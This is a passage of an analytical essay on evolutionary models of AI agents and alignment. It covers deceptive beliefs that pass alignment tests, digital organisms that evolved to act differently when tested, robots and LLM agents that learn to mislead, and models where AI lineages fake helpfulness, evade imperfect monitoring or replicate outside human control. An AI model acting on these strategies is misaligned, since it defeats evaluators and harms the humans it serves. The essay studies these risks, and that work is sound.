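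The agents had no information about the market's rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned any of this. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

The rise in the neutral control was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out a mutation bias towards careful, wordy prompts. The collapse in accuracy when tokens were costly is therefore stronger evidence of selection than the improvement when errors were costly. Accuracy rose by 57 points when errors were costly, but it rose by about half as much in the neutral runs. When tokens were costly, accuracy fell while the neutral runs improved, and it ended 57 points below them. The experiment also shows the side effect in only one direction. Fining errors should have increased token use, but the final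 443 tokens were not significantly more than the 383 in the neutral control.

The size of the collapse depends heavily on the choice of task. The experimenters picked arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on writing out the working. They turned off extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and gave the agents only a tool for submitting answers. With a calculator, an agent could probably have answered correctly without writing out any working. For questions that a model can answer from memory, the covariance between length and accuracy would be smaller, and a token charge would do less damage.

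The collapse also required a market that paid in full for wrong answers. Anyone who needed correct answers was like the outsider in the donation game, whose losses don't affect which agents get copied. Real providers charge for tokens too, but many of their customers notice errors. As a next step, the experimenters suggest a market that prices both traits. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning language models for audience approval made harmful behaviour more common.

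### Beliefs that pass the test

An alignment test is a proxy for what a model will do in the world. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when AI models are copied according to their scores on such a test. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs rather than a language model, and each belief is a pair of numbers. A belief's true value *v* is the good or harm it does in the world, and its alignment signal *a* is its effect on the model's test score. A question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the score is a weighted average of their signals. The program then chooses parents with the exponential rule, using the test score as the payoff, so true value has no direct effect on which models are copied.

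Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but improves the score, so that *v* is negative and *a* is positive. In the basic version, both numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

A geometrical argument gives this formula. The program draws two independent normal numbers, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and sets

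$$v = Z_1, \qquad a = \rho Z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z_2$$

Each belief is a point with coordinates $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The cloud of points is round, so the share of points in any wedge with its tip at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360°. Harmful beliefs lie to the left of the vertical axis, and beliefs with a positive signal lie above the line *a* = 0, which passes through the centre. If *ρ* is zero, this line is horizontal and the deceptive beliefs fill the upper left quarter, a wedge of 90°. A positive *ρ* tilts the line clockwise by arcsin(*ρ*), the angle whose sine is *ρ*. This raises the line to the left of the axis and narrows the wedge to 90° − arcsin(*ρ*). Dividing this angle by 360° gives the formula.

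With *ρ* at 0.5, the tilt is 30° and the wedge is 60°, so one sixth of beliefs (0.167) are deceptive. With *ρ* at 0.8, the tilt is 53.1° and the share is 0.102. At 0.95, the share is still 0.05. These are shares of all beliefs, but selection favours the half with positive signals, where the deceptive share is twice as high. With a correlation of 0.8, about a fifth of the beliefs that get a positive signal from the test would therefore be harmful.

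This explains most of what happens in the basic simulation, where each child is an exact copy of its parent. With *ρ* at zero, the deceptive share rose from an expected 0.25 to 0.347, because selection made positive signals more common and, without any correlation, about half of the beliefs behind those signals are harmful. The deceptive share fell to zero when *ρ* was 1. The strength of selection mostly affected how soon the population settled. It had little effect on the final mix of beliefs, since no mutations introduced new ones.

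Eicher next drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have an average true value of 0.7 and an average signal of 0.7. Neutral beliefs average 0.1 and 0.2, and deceptive ones −0.7 and 0.7. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final deceptive ratio was 0.318. Eicher calls this rise troubling, but the two figures measure different things. The 10% is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 0.318 is the share of all beliefs that have a negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster they came from. Many neutral beliefs qualify because their values are spread around a point close to zero. If values and signals vary independently within each cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other two clusters are equally common, about 24% of beliefs would count as deceptive before any selection. Half of these would come from the neutral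 cluster. Selection would then have raised the ratio by about a third rather than threefold.

In the runs with mutation, children occasionally exchanged a belief for a random one from the whole pool, which gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, the final test score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But average true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083. Lande and Arnold's equation predicts roughly this result. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, so if the three clusters are equally common, the covariance between the clusters' average signals and values is only about −0.01, and even strong selection on the score should barely change true value.

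Eicher then changed the test during the run. An adaptive test drops its weakest questions and adds new ones, such as questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that have become common. Used alone, the adaptive test left the test score about the same and lowered true value by 0.060 (*p* = 0.017). In other runs, the program simulated an improving evaluator by gradually raising the correlation between signals and true values. This reduced the deceptive ratio by 0.044 and the test score by 0.101. True value rose by 0.048, which narrowly missed significance.

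The best results came from combining the adaptive test, the improving evaluator and mutation. True value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive ratio fell by 0.087 (both *p* < 0.001). The test score fell by 0.006, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.554). In the conclusion, Eicher nevertheless claims significant improvements in all three measures. Eicher writes more accurately in the abstract that the combination maintained the test score.

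Eicher attributes the success to synergy between the three changes, but did not test them in pairs. An improving evaluator with a steady supply of new beliefs might do just as well without the adaptive test, which did harm when used alone. Eicher also assumes that the evaluator improves. In the simulation the programmer raises the correlation by changing a number, whereas a real evaluator has to find out which high-scoring behaviour is harmful.

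### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Beliefs in Eicher's simulation can't change their signal in response to a test, but Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, accidentally produced a population whose test results stopped predicting its behaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how he was studying whether digital organisms, programs that copy themselves, would evolve to withstand harmful mutations when mutation rates were high. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, which would have obscured the effect, so he tried to prevent any increase in copying speed.

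Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but still copied quickly everywhere else.

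Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so organisms could no longer tell them apart. Copying speeds kept rising, though less than before. Some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, at random. A mutant that performs a task half of the time has a 50% chance of appearing slow in its single test, and if it passes, it can still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

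Initially, speed in the test and speed in the main environment were practically the same trait. Selection favored low speed in the test and high speed in the main environment, so only mutations that separated the two could spread. Selection therefore also acted on the covariance that made the test informative, which makes it risky to assume a constant *G* for any test that decides who is copied.

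The outcome also depended on Ofria's set-up. The organisms could read their inputs, so they could distinguish the test, where the inputs were fixed, from the main environment. Every mutant took the test, which gave selection many chances to find one that passed. The source doesn't report the number of runs or any measured speeds, so the episode shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often. The organisms were also short programs with no awareness of being tested. To evolve different behaviour under test, a population needs a detectable difference between the test and the main environment, heritable variation in how agents respond to that difference, and an advantage for those that pass. Randomising the inputs removed the difference, and the organisms then exploited the fact that each was tested only once.

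### Deception between competitors

Ofria's organisms evolved to produce a misleading measurement, and simulated robots have evolved to mislead one another. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) put groups of ten robots into an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, which the others could see. The best-scoring fifth of 1,000 robots became parents, and the program assigned their offspring to groups at random. This went on for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

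The robots began with random genes and flashed blue light at random. As they became better at finding the food and staying there, more of their flashes occurred near it, so blue light became a sign of food and robots evolved to approach it. But the food had room for only eight of the ten robots, so a robot that lit up while feeding attracted rivals that might push it away. From about the sixteenth generation, the information in the light fell steeply, mainly because robots evolved to flash less near food than elsewhere. By the end, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food.

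The robots never hid the food completely, because selection for hiding it weakened as they got better at it. Once blue light revealed little about where the food was, other robots followed it less, so a robot that still flashed near food lost little. Mutations that increased flashing were then only slightly harmful, and they persisted. In the final generations, 11.2% of the robots still lit up more than half of the time they were near food.

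An earlier experiment in the same arena shows how much this depends on whom selection rewards. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) compared groups of clones with groups of unrelated robots, and selection of the best individuals with selection of the best groups. Three of the four combinations produced useful signals. With clones and group selection, for example, robots in 12 of 20 populations signalled near food and were attracted to the light, and those in the other eight signalled near poison. Only unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to deceive. They flashed far from the food, and in 17 of 20 populations the others still tended to approach the light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the experimenters had disabled.

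In both experiments, deception evolved from a correlation that the experimenters had built into the arena without writing a rule for it. Robots crowd around food, so even random flashing indicates where the food is, and receivers evolve to rely on it. A false signal works only while receivers rely on the flashing. Because space at the food is limited, a robot loses points when others find it there, so selection favors hiding the food's location. If there had been room for everyone, a robot would have lost much less by revealing it.

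"Deception" here describes a behaviour's effect and implies no intention. *After 150 years of watching* cites the robots of Floreano and colleagues as evidence that functionally deceptive behaviour may arise in simple systems, and proposes comparing deceptive behaviours by their complexity or by how well they work across contexts. Language-model agents can deceive in a wider range of contexts than the robots, whose deception is tied to one light in one arena. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. The change came from agents reflecting on and rewriting their own instructions, not from selection among agents.

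Other models include deception from the start and examine its effects. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 agents that imitate strategies with higher payoffs. In each game, agents can contribute to a common pool, which the program triples and shares out equally, or take a share without contributing. They can also stay out for a small fixed payoff, or contribute and give up some of their payoff to punish non-contributors. Without deceivers, agents that contribute and punish others individually made up 99.8% of the population in the long run. Adding deceivers, which contribute nothing but pass for contributors and so escape punishment, cut the punishers' share to 13.3%. Deceivers reached 29.5% and open free-riders 32.4%.

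The assumptions about how much payoff an agent loses by deceiving make it almost certain that deceivers will invade. The loss depends on how many others the agent has to fool and on how distrustful they are, and distrust is proportional to the number of open free-riders. A population of punishers has no open free-riders, so the first deceiver loses nothing by maintaining its disguise, escapes punishment and keeps its contribution. If convincing others greatly reduced an agent's payoff even in a trusting population, deceivers might not spread at all.

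Sarkadi and colleagues also tested several ways of policing deception. Cooperation returned when individual agents investigated others case by case and punished both deceivers and open free-riders. These investigators lose some of their payoff for each agent they question, including the honest ones, and a tax on cooperators funds their reward.

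## Does care for humans survive competition among agents?

Care for humans is harder to sustain than cooperation among agents because humans, like the outsider in the donation game, normally give nothing back to the agents that help them. Competition between groups doesn't solve this, since a group that sends half its output to humans has only half left to grow with.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) looks for rules that would keep agents serving humans even when humans no longer control them. Serving humans slows the agents' growth even when all of them do it, and the rules have to protect the practice despite this.

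### The farming game

Chassang's agents run farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and beer requires both. Each round, every farmer plants a crop and then meets a random partner who grows the other one. They brew beer if both agree to trade, and otherwise neither gets anything. Each farmer then sends a share *s* of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. A fixed number of farms die, and existing farmers win the vacant places with a probability proportional to what they invested. A new farm inherits its parent's rules.

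In the mathematical version, each trade yields 1 unit of beer per farmer. Suppose a share *x* of farmers give *s* to humans, the others keep everything, and everyone trades with everyone. Sharers invest 1 − *s*, selfish farmers invest 1, and the average is 1 − *sx*. Chassang divides the replicator equation by average fitness because the number of new farms is fixed, which leads to

$$\dot{x} = x\,\frac{(1-s)-(1-sx)}{1-sx} = -\frac{s\,x(1-x)}{1-sx}$$

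This is negative for every mixture, so sharing dies out, as cooperation did in the well-mixed donation game. But farmers need partners, so they can punish anyone who doesn't share by refusing to trade with them.

### Why finite chains of enforcement unravel

In a population of enforcers, who share half their beer and trade only with sharers, a selfish mutant finds no partners and dies out. But a mutant that shares and trades with anyone does as well as the enforcers, because nobody checks whom it trades with. Such lenient farmers can become common by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, a selfish newcomer can trade more than half the time. It then invests more than 0.5 on average, more than a sharer can, so selfishness spreads.

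The enforcers could add a second rule and refuse to trade with lenient farmers. This protects the first rule, but nobody enforces the second. However many levels a population adds, a mutant can drop the top one without losing any partners, which leaves the level below unprotected. Chassang proves that no population with a finite number of levels can both give something to humans and be evolutionarily stable. An all-selfish population is stable, because a lone sharer invests half as much as its neighbours and a lone enforcer finds no one it is willing to trade with.

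The proof allows for enforcement to fail slowly. Dropping the top rule brings no advantage while everyone still follows the rules below it, so the decay starts through random drift, which can be slow in a large population.

### A rule that protects itself

A recursive rule ensures that the top rule is enforced too. Farmers who hold it trade only with farmers who follow all the same rules, including this one. A mutant that weakens any part of the rules can then trade only with other mutants.

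Let *ε* be the share of mutants. A recursive enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − *ε* and invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*) on average. The mutants can trade only with one another, so they invest at most *ε*. The enforcers do better as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

Agents that share half their beer can drive out any invading group smaller than one third of the population. If they shared 90%, the limit would be only 9%, so more generous norms are easier to displace.

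The rule harms those who follow it when they are rare. If enforcers who share half make up less than two thirds of the population and the rest are selfish, the enforcers invest less than the selfish farmers and become rarer still. The rule's stability also doesn't depend on its content, since farmers who kept all their beer and excluded everyone who shared would be even harder to displace.

### Repeated mutation

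Evolutionary stability concerns a single small invasion. In a finite population, mutants keep arriving, and by luck they will eventually exceed one third. Economists and biologists therefore use another criterion, stochastic stability. They assume a small, constant mutation rate, calculate the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run, and then let the mutation rate approach zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share doesn't vanish in this limit.

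When mutations are rare, the population is nearly always uniform, so its long-run behaviour depends on how often a single mutant takes over. Traulsen and Hauert's formula for fixation applies here. For selfish mutants among *N* farms, the ratio $\gamma_j$ is (1 − *s*)(*N* − *j*)/*j*, and the sum in the formula comes to $(2-s)^{N-1}$. The probabilities that a lone selfish farmer (*S*) takes over from enforcers, and that a lone enforcer (*E*) takes over from selfish farmers, are

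$$\phi_S = \frac{1}{(2-s)^{N-1}}, \qquad \phi_E = \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}$$

With half the beer shared and *N* = 10, these probabilities are 2.6% and 0.005%. Both are below the 10% chance a neutral mutant would have, so selection opposes both kinds of invader, but the selfish one is 512 times as likely to succeed. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the population spends 1/513 of its time, or about 0.2%, as enforcers. This share stays above zero for any fixed *N*, but it roughly halves with each extra farm and approaches zero as the population grows. In that sense the norm is stochastically unstable, although it is evolutionarily stable.

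The 0.2% doesn't measure how soon the norm fails. With *N* = 100, a lone selfish mutant would succeed about once in 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> attempts, so if mutations are rare, the norm could outlast any period that matters in practice. Frequent mutations make it fail sooner because many mutants can be present at once. Mutation bias also hurts the norm. Chassang calls equal mutation rates optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it.

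### Pragmatic enforcement

Recursive enforcers lose when they are few because they give beer away and refuse most partners. Chassang's alternative is a pragmatic rule whose followers do both only when they are numerous. The table shows the thresholds Chassang uses in one calculation.

| Pragmatic farmers' share of the population | Whom they trade with | What they give to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Everyone | Nothing |
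| 50% to 85% | One another | Nothing |
| 85% to 95% | One another | An amount rising from nothing to half |
| Above 95% | One another | Half |

The rule must stop pragmatic farmers from excluding others until at least half the population is pragmatic. It must also stop them from sharing until the pragmatic fraction reaches at least 1/(2 − *s*), where *s* is the largest fraction they ever give. If *s* is one half, sharing can start when two thirds of the population is pragmatic. Under these conditions, pragmatic farmers never invest less than selfish ones. When less than 50% of the population is pragmatic, the two types do equally well. At 60%, pragmatic farmers trade 60% of the time and selfish ones 40%.

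Chassang proves that under these conditions, as mutations become rare, a population of any size spends at least half its time in the all-pragmatic state. With the thresholds in the table and *N* = 10, the fixation formula gives about 99%, compared with 0.2% for recursive enforcers.

The drawback is that humans get nothing until pragmatic farmers have a large majority. Until they make up half the population, they behave exactly like selfish farmers. This creates a risk that a model with only two types can't capture. While pragmatic farmers are a minority, a mutation that deletes the instruction to share has no effect on fitness, so the instruction could decay just as unused inherited goals did in Ackley and Littman's world. By the time apparently pragmatic farmers were a majority, many of them might have lost the instruction to share.

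### Four constitutions on a hundred farms

Chassang also ran the game with language-model agents. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a constitution, a short list of principles that the model read before it acted. All farms in a run started with one of four constitutions:

- **Altruist:** give humans at least half the beer, and avoid rotten seeds.
- **Altruistic enforcer:** do the same, and reject partners who don't commit to giving at least 40%.
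- **Norm enforcer:** also reject partners who don't restrict whom they trade with, or who don't require their own partners to be selective.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** keep these rules, but give only 30% if the partner doesn't commit to sharing. If humans received less than 40% of all beer in the last round, accept any partner who gives them something.

Each round, 40 farms died and investors won the replacements. At the end of the round, the model had a 25% chance, for each farm, of rewriting one principle from scratch using only that farm's latest results. The model then revised every constitution as a whole, with instructions to preserve existing principles and add new observations, such as which seeds had good yields.

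The table shows averages over ten runs for each constitution. The first column of figures is the percentage of beer that went to humans, which Chassang calls the alignment share.

| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Beer to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
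| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave away a larger share than altruistic enforcers, but humans got hardly any more beer, because so many trades failed. Pragmatic farms rejected about as many trades and still delivered roughly a quarter more beer than either (*p* ≈ 0.05). The alignment share fell over time under all four constitutions. In rounds 80 to 100, it averaged about 6% across the altruists, altruistic enforcers and norm enforcers. Farms usually moved away from sharing gradually, as the model weakened the principle, attached conditions to it, or crowded it out with notes on seeds and growth.

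The ranking was the same in ten runs per constitution with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, where the alignment shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model. These runs don't establish that selection caused the decline, because the paper and its appendices report no neutral control, in which farms would reproduce at random while the model kept rewriting their constitutions.

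A rough calculation suggests how much such a control might matter. Each rewrite targets one of the constitution's ten slots at random, including empty ones, so the sharing principle has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round. It would survive all 100 rounds in only 8% of lineages. Without selection, if farms gave half their beer while they had the principle and nothing afterwards, humans would receive 18% of the beer over the whole run and about 5% in rounds 80 to 100. The actual figures are not far off, at 13.9% for the altruists and about 6% for the late rounds.

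This estimate ignores the second revision, which might weaken a principle or restore it, and farms that lose the principle may still share a little. One comparison is also evidence against the estimate. Short constitutions should lose their principles faster when the model can overwrite only filled slots, but in single runs with gpt-5-mini, altruists gave slightly more under that rule (19.1%) than when the model could also pick empty slots (16.3%). Random overwriting could still plausibly explain much of the decline.

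The differences between constitutions are better evidence of selection, because each principle faces the same risk of being overwritten. But they could also come from how often each constitution mentions giving beer to humans: once in the altruist constitution, twice in each enforcer constitution, and three times in the pragmatic one. A model that has lost the sharing principle might infer from the remaining ones that it should share. Pragmatic farms were also told each round the average share that humans had received, which was an extra reminder. A neutral run for each constitution would show how much of the ranking remains without selection.

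The guarantee in Chassang's theorem also doesn't cover the pragmatic constitution. The theorem applies to a rule under which agents share nothing when few of them follow it, whereas farms with the pragmatic constitution are supposed to give humans at least 30% whoever their trading partners are. These farms therefore remain at a disadvantage in a selfish population.

### When agents can't read one another

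Enforcement in the farming game works because farmers know one another's rules before they trade. But a farm can still exploit the experimental constitutions by giving exactly 40%. Enforcers give half but accept partners who commit to 40%, so the farm keeps all its partners and invests a fifth more than they do.

Exclusion wouldn't work if a farm could promise half and give nothing. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found the same dependence on visibility when they studied how preferences evolve. Chassang considers visibility the most important of the model's strong assumptions. Anthropic, for example, publishes details of the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, but outsiders would find it harder to check that Claude applies it to every important decision. Chassang suggests that agents might instead judge partners by their past choices.

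Judging by past choices relies on imperfect evidence. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how damaging small imperfections can be in a related model. In its economy, machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. Humans own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software divides its output between consumer goods and new machines. A machine of type *n* builds up to *n* copies of itself, including the software, before it makes anything for humans. Each machine needs one replacement, so humans are best off with *n* = 1.

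Prices can stop other types from spreading if buyers can read the software perfectly. If machines with *n* above 1 sell for nothing, a firm that has one earns nothing from the extra copies, so it supplies less electricity and the machine builds at most one copy. An economy that serves humans as well as possible can then be evolutionarily stable.

If buyers can't read the software, a mutant with *n* = 1.1 gets as much electricity as any other machine but builds 10% more copies, so its numbers grow by 10% per generation. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines build only machines, and humans consume nothing.

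The most striking result concerns the case in between. Buyers observe how many copies a machine's parent built, plus a random error of at most *d*. In an economy of machines with *n* = 1, any reading above 1 + *d* must come from a mutant. Even if the market destroys all copies with such readings, the mutants multiply each generation by at least

$$n\,G(1+d-n)$$

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. At *n* = 1, this equals 1. If *n* rises slightly, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the risk of detection rises much more slowly because errors near the maximum are very rare. A small enough deviation therefore always spreads, however accurate the readings are. The economy in which humans get nothing is again the only stable one.

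The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, which depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose the likelihood of an error is highest at zero and falls linearly to zero at *d*. With *d* at 0.1, a mutant with *n* = 1.01 would double its numbers in about 140 generations if the market destroyed every copy it detected. With *d* at 0.01, even the best-placed mutant would need about 14,000 generations.

The result also depends on the errors tapering off smoothly. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the market would catch a mutant with *n* = 1.01 about 5% of the time, which more than cancels its 1% advantage. So the theorem is strong evidence that monitoring can miss small deviations, but weaker evidence that any imperfection must lead to disaster.

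### When humans reward the lineages that help them

In Chassang's game, other agents have to make sharing worthwhile. Humans could do this themselves if they still had something AI systems need. They would then be in the position of the outsider who repays help and stops when an agent refuses to help.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this kind of repayment. In their model, the AI systems in a lineage, such as the copies of one model family, inherit the same policy. In each generation, a copy either uses all its resources to replicate or uses a share *c* of them to help humans and the rest to replicate. The lineage's policy is *f*, the probability that a copy helps.

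With probability *p*, a shock such as an infrastructure failure hits all copies at once, and humans can restore some of them. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability *a* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *a*. The difference, *r* = 2*a* − 1, measures how well humans target their help. It is 1 if they never make a mistake and 0 if they restore both kinds equally often.

Shocks multiply the size of a whole lineage, so the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average *logarithm* of growth, which may not be the one with the most copies on average. In the simplest case, humans target perfectly and lineages can't restore themselves. The growth rate is then

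$$I(f) = p\log(f h_H) + (1-p)\log\big(m(1-cf)\big)$$

where $h_H$ is the number of copies that a restored instance leaves after a shock, and *m* is the number that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation. A lineage that never helps goes extinct at the first shock because nobody restores it. One that always helps pays *c* in every normal generation. The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, at *f* = *p*/*c*. If shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping uses up 10% of a copy's resources, the winning lineage helps 20% of the time.

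Lo and Zhao's theorem covers the general case. Humans may also reward copies in normal generations, by an amount *B* measured as a fraction of *m*, and lineages may have their own restoration capacity $h_A$. If *r* is positive and *rB* is less than *c*, the best policy is

$$f^* = \frac{p\,(1+(1-a)B)}{c-rB} \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{1-a}{r} \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

with negative results counting as 0 and results above 1 counting as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against shocks. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed copies get when humans restore them by mistake. The third subtracts the protection that a lineage can provide for itself.

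If *rB* is at least *c*, the expected reward offsets the sacrifice even in normal generations, and selection favours lineages that always help. Lo and Zhao compare this with Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness. For example, if humans are right 90% of the time, *r* is 0.8, and a reward of 12.5% is enough when helping uses 10% of a copy's resources.

If *r* is zero, selection favours giving humans no help, however much they give in return. Suppose AI services make people healthier and richer, and people then build more data centres for every lineage. The lineages that provided the services gain no more than those that didn't, just as cooperators and defectors receive the same gifts in the well-mixed donation game.

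Without normal-time rewards, and with the same 2% and 10%, selection favours some help only if humans target correctly more than 85.5% of the time, even when lineages depend on them completely. If humans always target correctly, help still disappears once a lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about 20% of the humans' capacity.

The formula also assumes that copies act independently, so a lineage can have helpful and self-directed copies at the same time, but copies of one model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that if all copies make the same choice in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the same example, with perfect targeting, selection then favours always helping only if the lineage's own capacity is below about 0.6% of what humans provide.

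### How the reward can disappear

Evolution can undermine these conditions, for example if a lineage invests in restoring itself instead of helping humans. If shocks are rare enough that *p* is no greater than *c*, selection favours this investment as soon as it gives more protection per unit of resources than helping does. Help then drops abruptly to zero.

Population growth alone can have a similar effect. If human restoration capacity is fixed, a larger AI population gets less of it per copy, so each lineage's own capacity matters more. If AI systems can keep growing without human support, help eventually stops being worthwhile, even if the technology and the accuracy of human judgement stay the same.

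Humans may also stop targeting their help. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, so if everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, people who evaluate do worse than those who don't, and selection removes them. In the model, evaluating is a heritable human trait, so this happens over human generations. Governments could fund evaluation through taxes much sooner, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions.

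Even if selection favours some help, that help may not be enough for humans to survive. In the model, helpful AI activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong per copy and can grow without limit, more than half of all activity has to be helpful for humans to survive. The 20% from the earlier example would fall well short. Humans have some protection if AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, because a shrinking human population can restore fewer copies, and the AI population shrinks with it.

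To see how demanding the requirement is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, with no normal-time rewards and no self-restoration. In 2.4% of them, selection favoured enough help for humans to survive. A normal-time reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. Nobody knows the real parameter values and the ranges were only illustrative, so these figures aren't probabilities of survival. They do suggest that regular rewards for helpful systems would be more reliable than rescue after rare disasters.

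While humans still control which systems run, they can also penalise lineages that don't help. But evaluators make mistakes, and a lineage may avoid the penalty by only appearing helpful or by replicating outside human control. In one example, helping uses up 10% of a copy's resources, faking it 15% and escaping 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Genuine help wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's offspring. Below this range, ignoring humans does better, and above it, helpful copies lose so many offspring to mistaken penalties that faking does better.

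Penalties also stop working when control ends. Suppose humans then restore helpful and self-directed copies equally often, and helping uses 5% of a copy's resources. In a normal generation, a lineage that always helps shrinks by 5% relative to one that never does. After 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation, the ratio of the helpful lineage's size to the other's has fallen to about 8% of its starting value.

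## How far can a simulation result be trusted?

Anyone who writes a simulation has to settle many details that seem unimportant, such as whether agents update together or one at a time, and which of two agents gets copied when their scores are equal. Sometimes the result depends on one of them. Researchers have discovered this by rebuilding well-known models of cooperation and changing a single rule, or by running the models for longer.

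### Updating together or one at a time

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that cooperators can survive on a grid even if players have no memory. Each player played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and then adopted the move of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors formed changing patterns, and both persisted indefinitely.

In *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) questioned Nowak and May's choice to have all players update at the same moment, since animals and people rarely act in sync. They ran the same game on a 99-by-99 grid, starting with one defector in the middle and cooperators everywhere else. The original pattern appeared when players updated together, but when they updated one at a time, at the same average rate, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.

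A small calculation suggests why. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 point each when they meet, a defector earns 1.9 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player meets its eight neighbours and also itself, as in the original. Along a straight border, a cooperator meets six cooperators (including itself) and earns 6, while a defector meets three and earns 5.7. The defectors on the border therefore copy the cooperators. If they all switch at once, the cooperators gain a row. If only one switches, the defectors on either side of it have four cooperators to exploit and earn 7.6. The highest-scoring cooperators near the new cooperator earn only 7, so it copies the defectors and switches back.

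A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbors and earns 9.5. A cooperator can earn at most 9, so defectors spread from the corners under either rule. Cooperators can offset this only by spreading along the edges, which they can't do one at a time.

The timing matters much less when the payoff is 1.5 instead of 1.9. The defectors beside a lone newcomer earn 6, while the best cooperators nearby earn 7, so the newcomer remains a cooperator. Defectors at the corners earn 7.5 and no longer advance.

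This may explain how both sides of the dispute could be right. In a 1994 reply, Nowak and his co-authors reported that their essential results held in continuous time, on irregular layouts in two or three dimensions, and when chance partly decided who won. The general claim that local interaction can sustain cooperation held up, but the range of payoffs over which it does so and the amount of cooperation depend on the update rule.

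Simultaneous updating doesn't always favour cooperation. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation returned when players updated one at a time but reacted to old scores, and that longer delays led to more cooperation. The effect of timing is reversed in the snowdrift game when each agent inherits a probability of cooperating. According to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, a grid then promotes cooperation only if agents update at different times, and inhibits it if they update together.

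### Helping agents that look alike

In 2001 Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a model in which agents help others that resemble them. Each of the 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. In each generation an agent meets a few others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping takes 0.1 points from the giver and adds 1 to the receiver's score. With three meetings per agent, 73.6% of meetings led to help. Riolo and his colleagues concluded that helping those who are similar enough can establish cooperation without reciprocity.

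Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model twice from its published description. The two new versions agreed with each other but not always with the original. With two meetings per agent, the original paper reported help in 4.3% of meetings, while both new versions produced 42.6%. The program compares each agent with a random other and copies the higher scorer, and the discrepancy arose because the description did not specify how to handle ties. Keeping the current agent in a tie gave 4.4%, close to the published figure.

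Edmonds and Hales then changed other rules. These are their results with three meetings per agent.

| Version of the model | Meetings that led to help |
|---|---|
| Published result | 73.6% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, ties broken at random | 75.3% |
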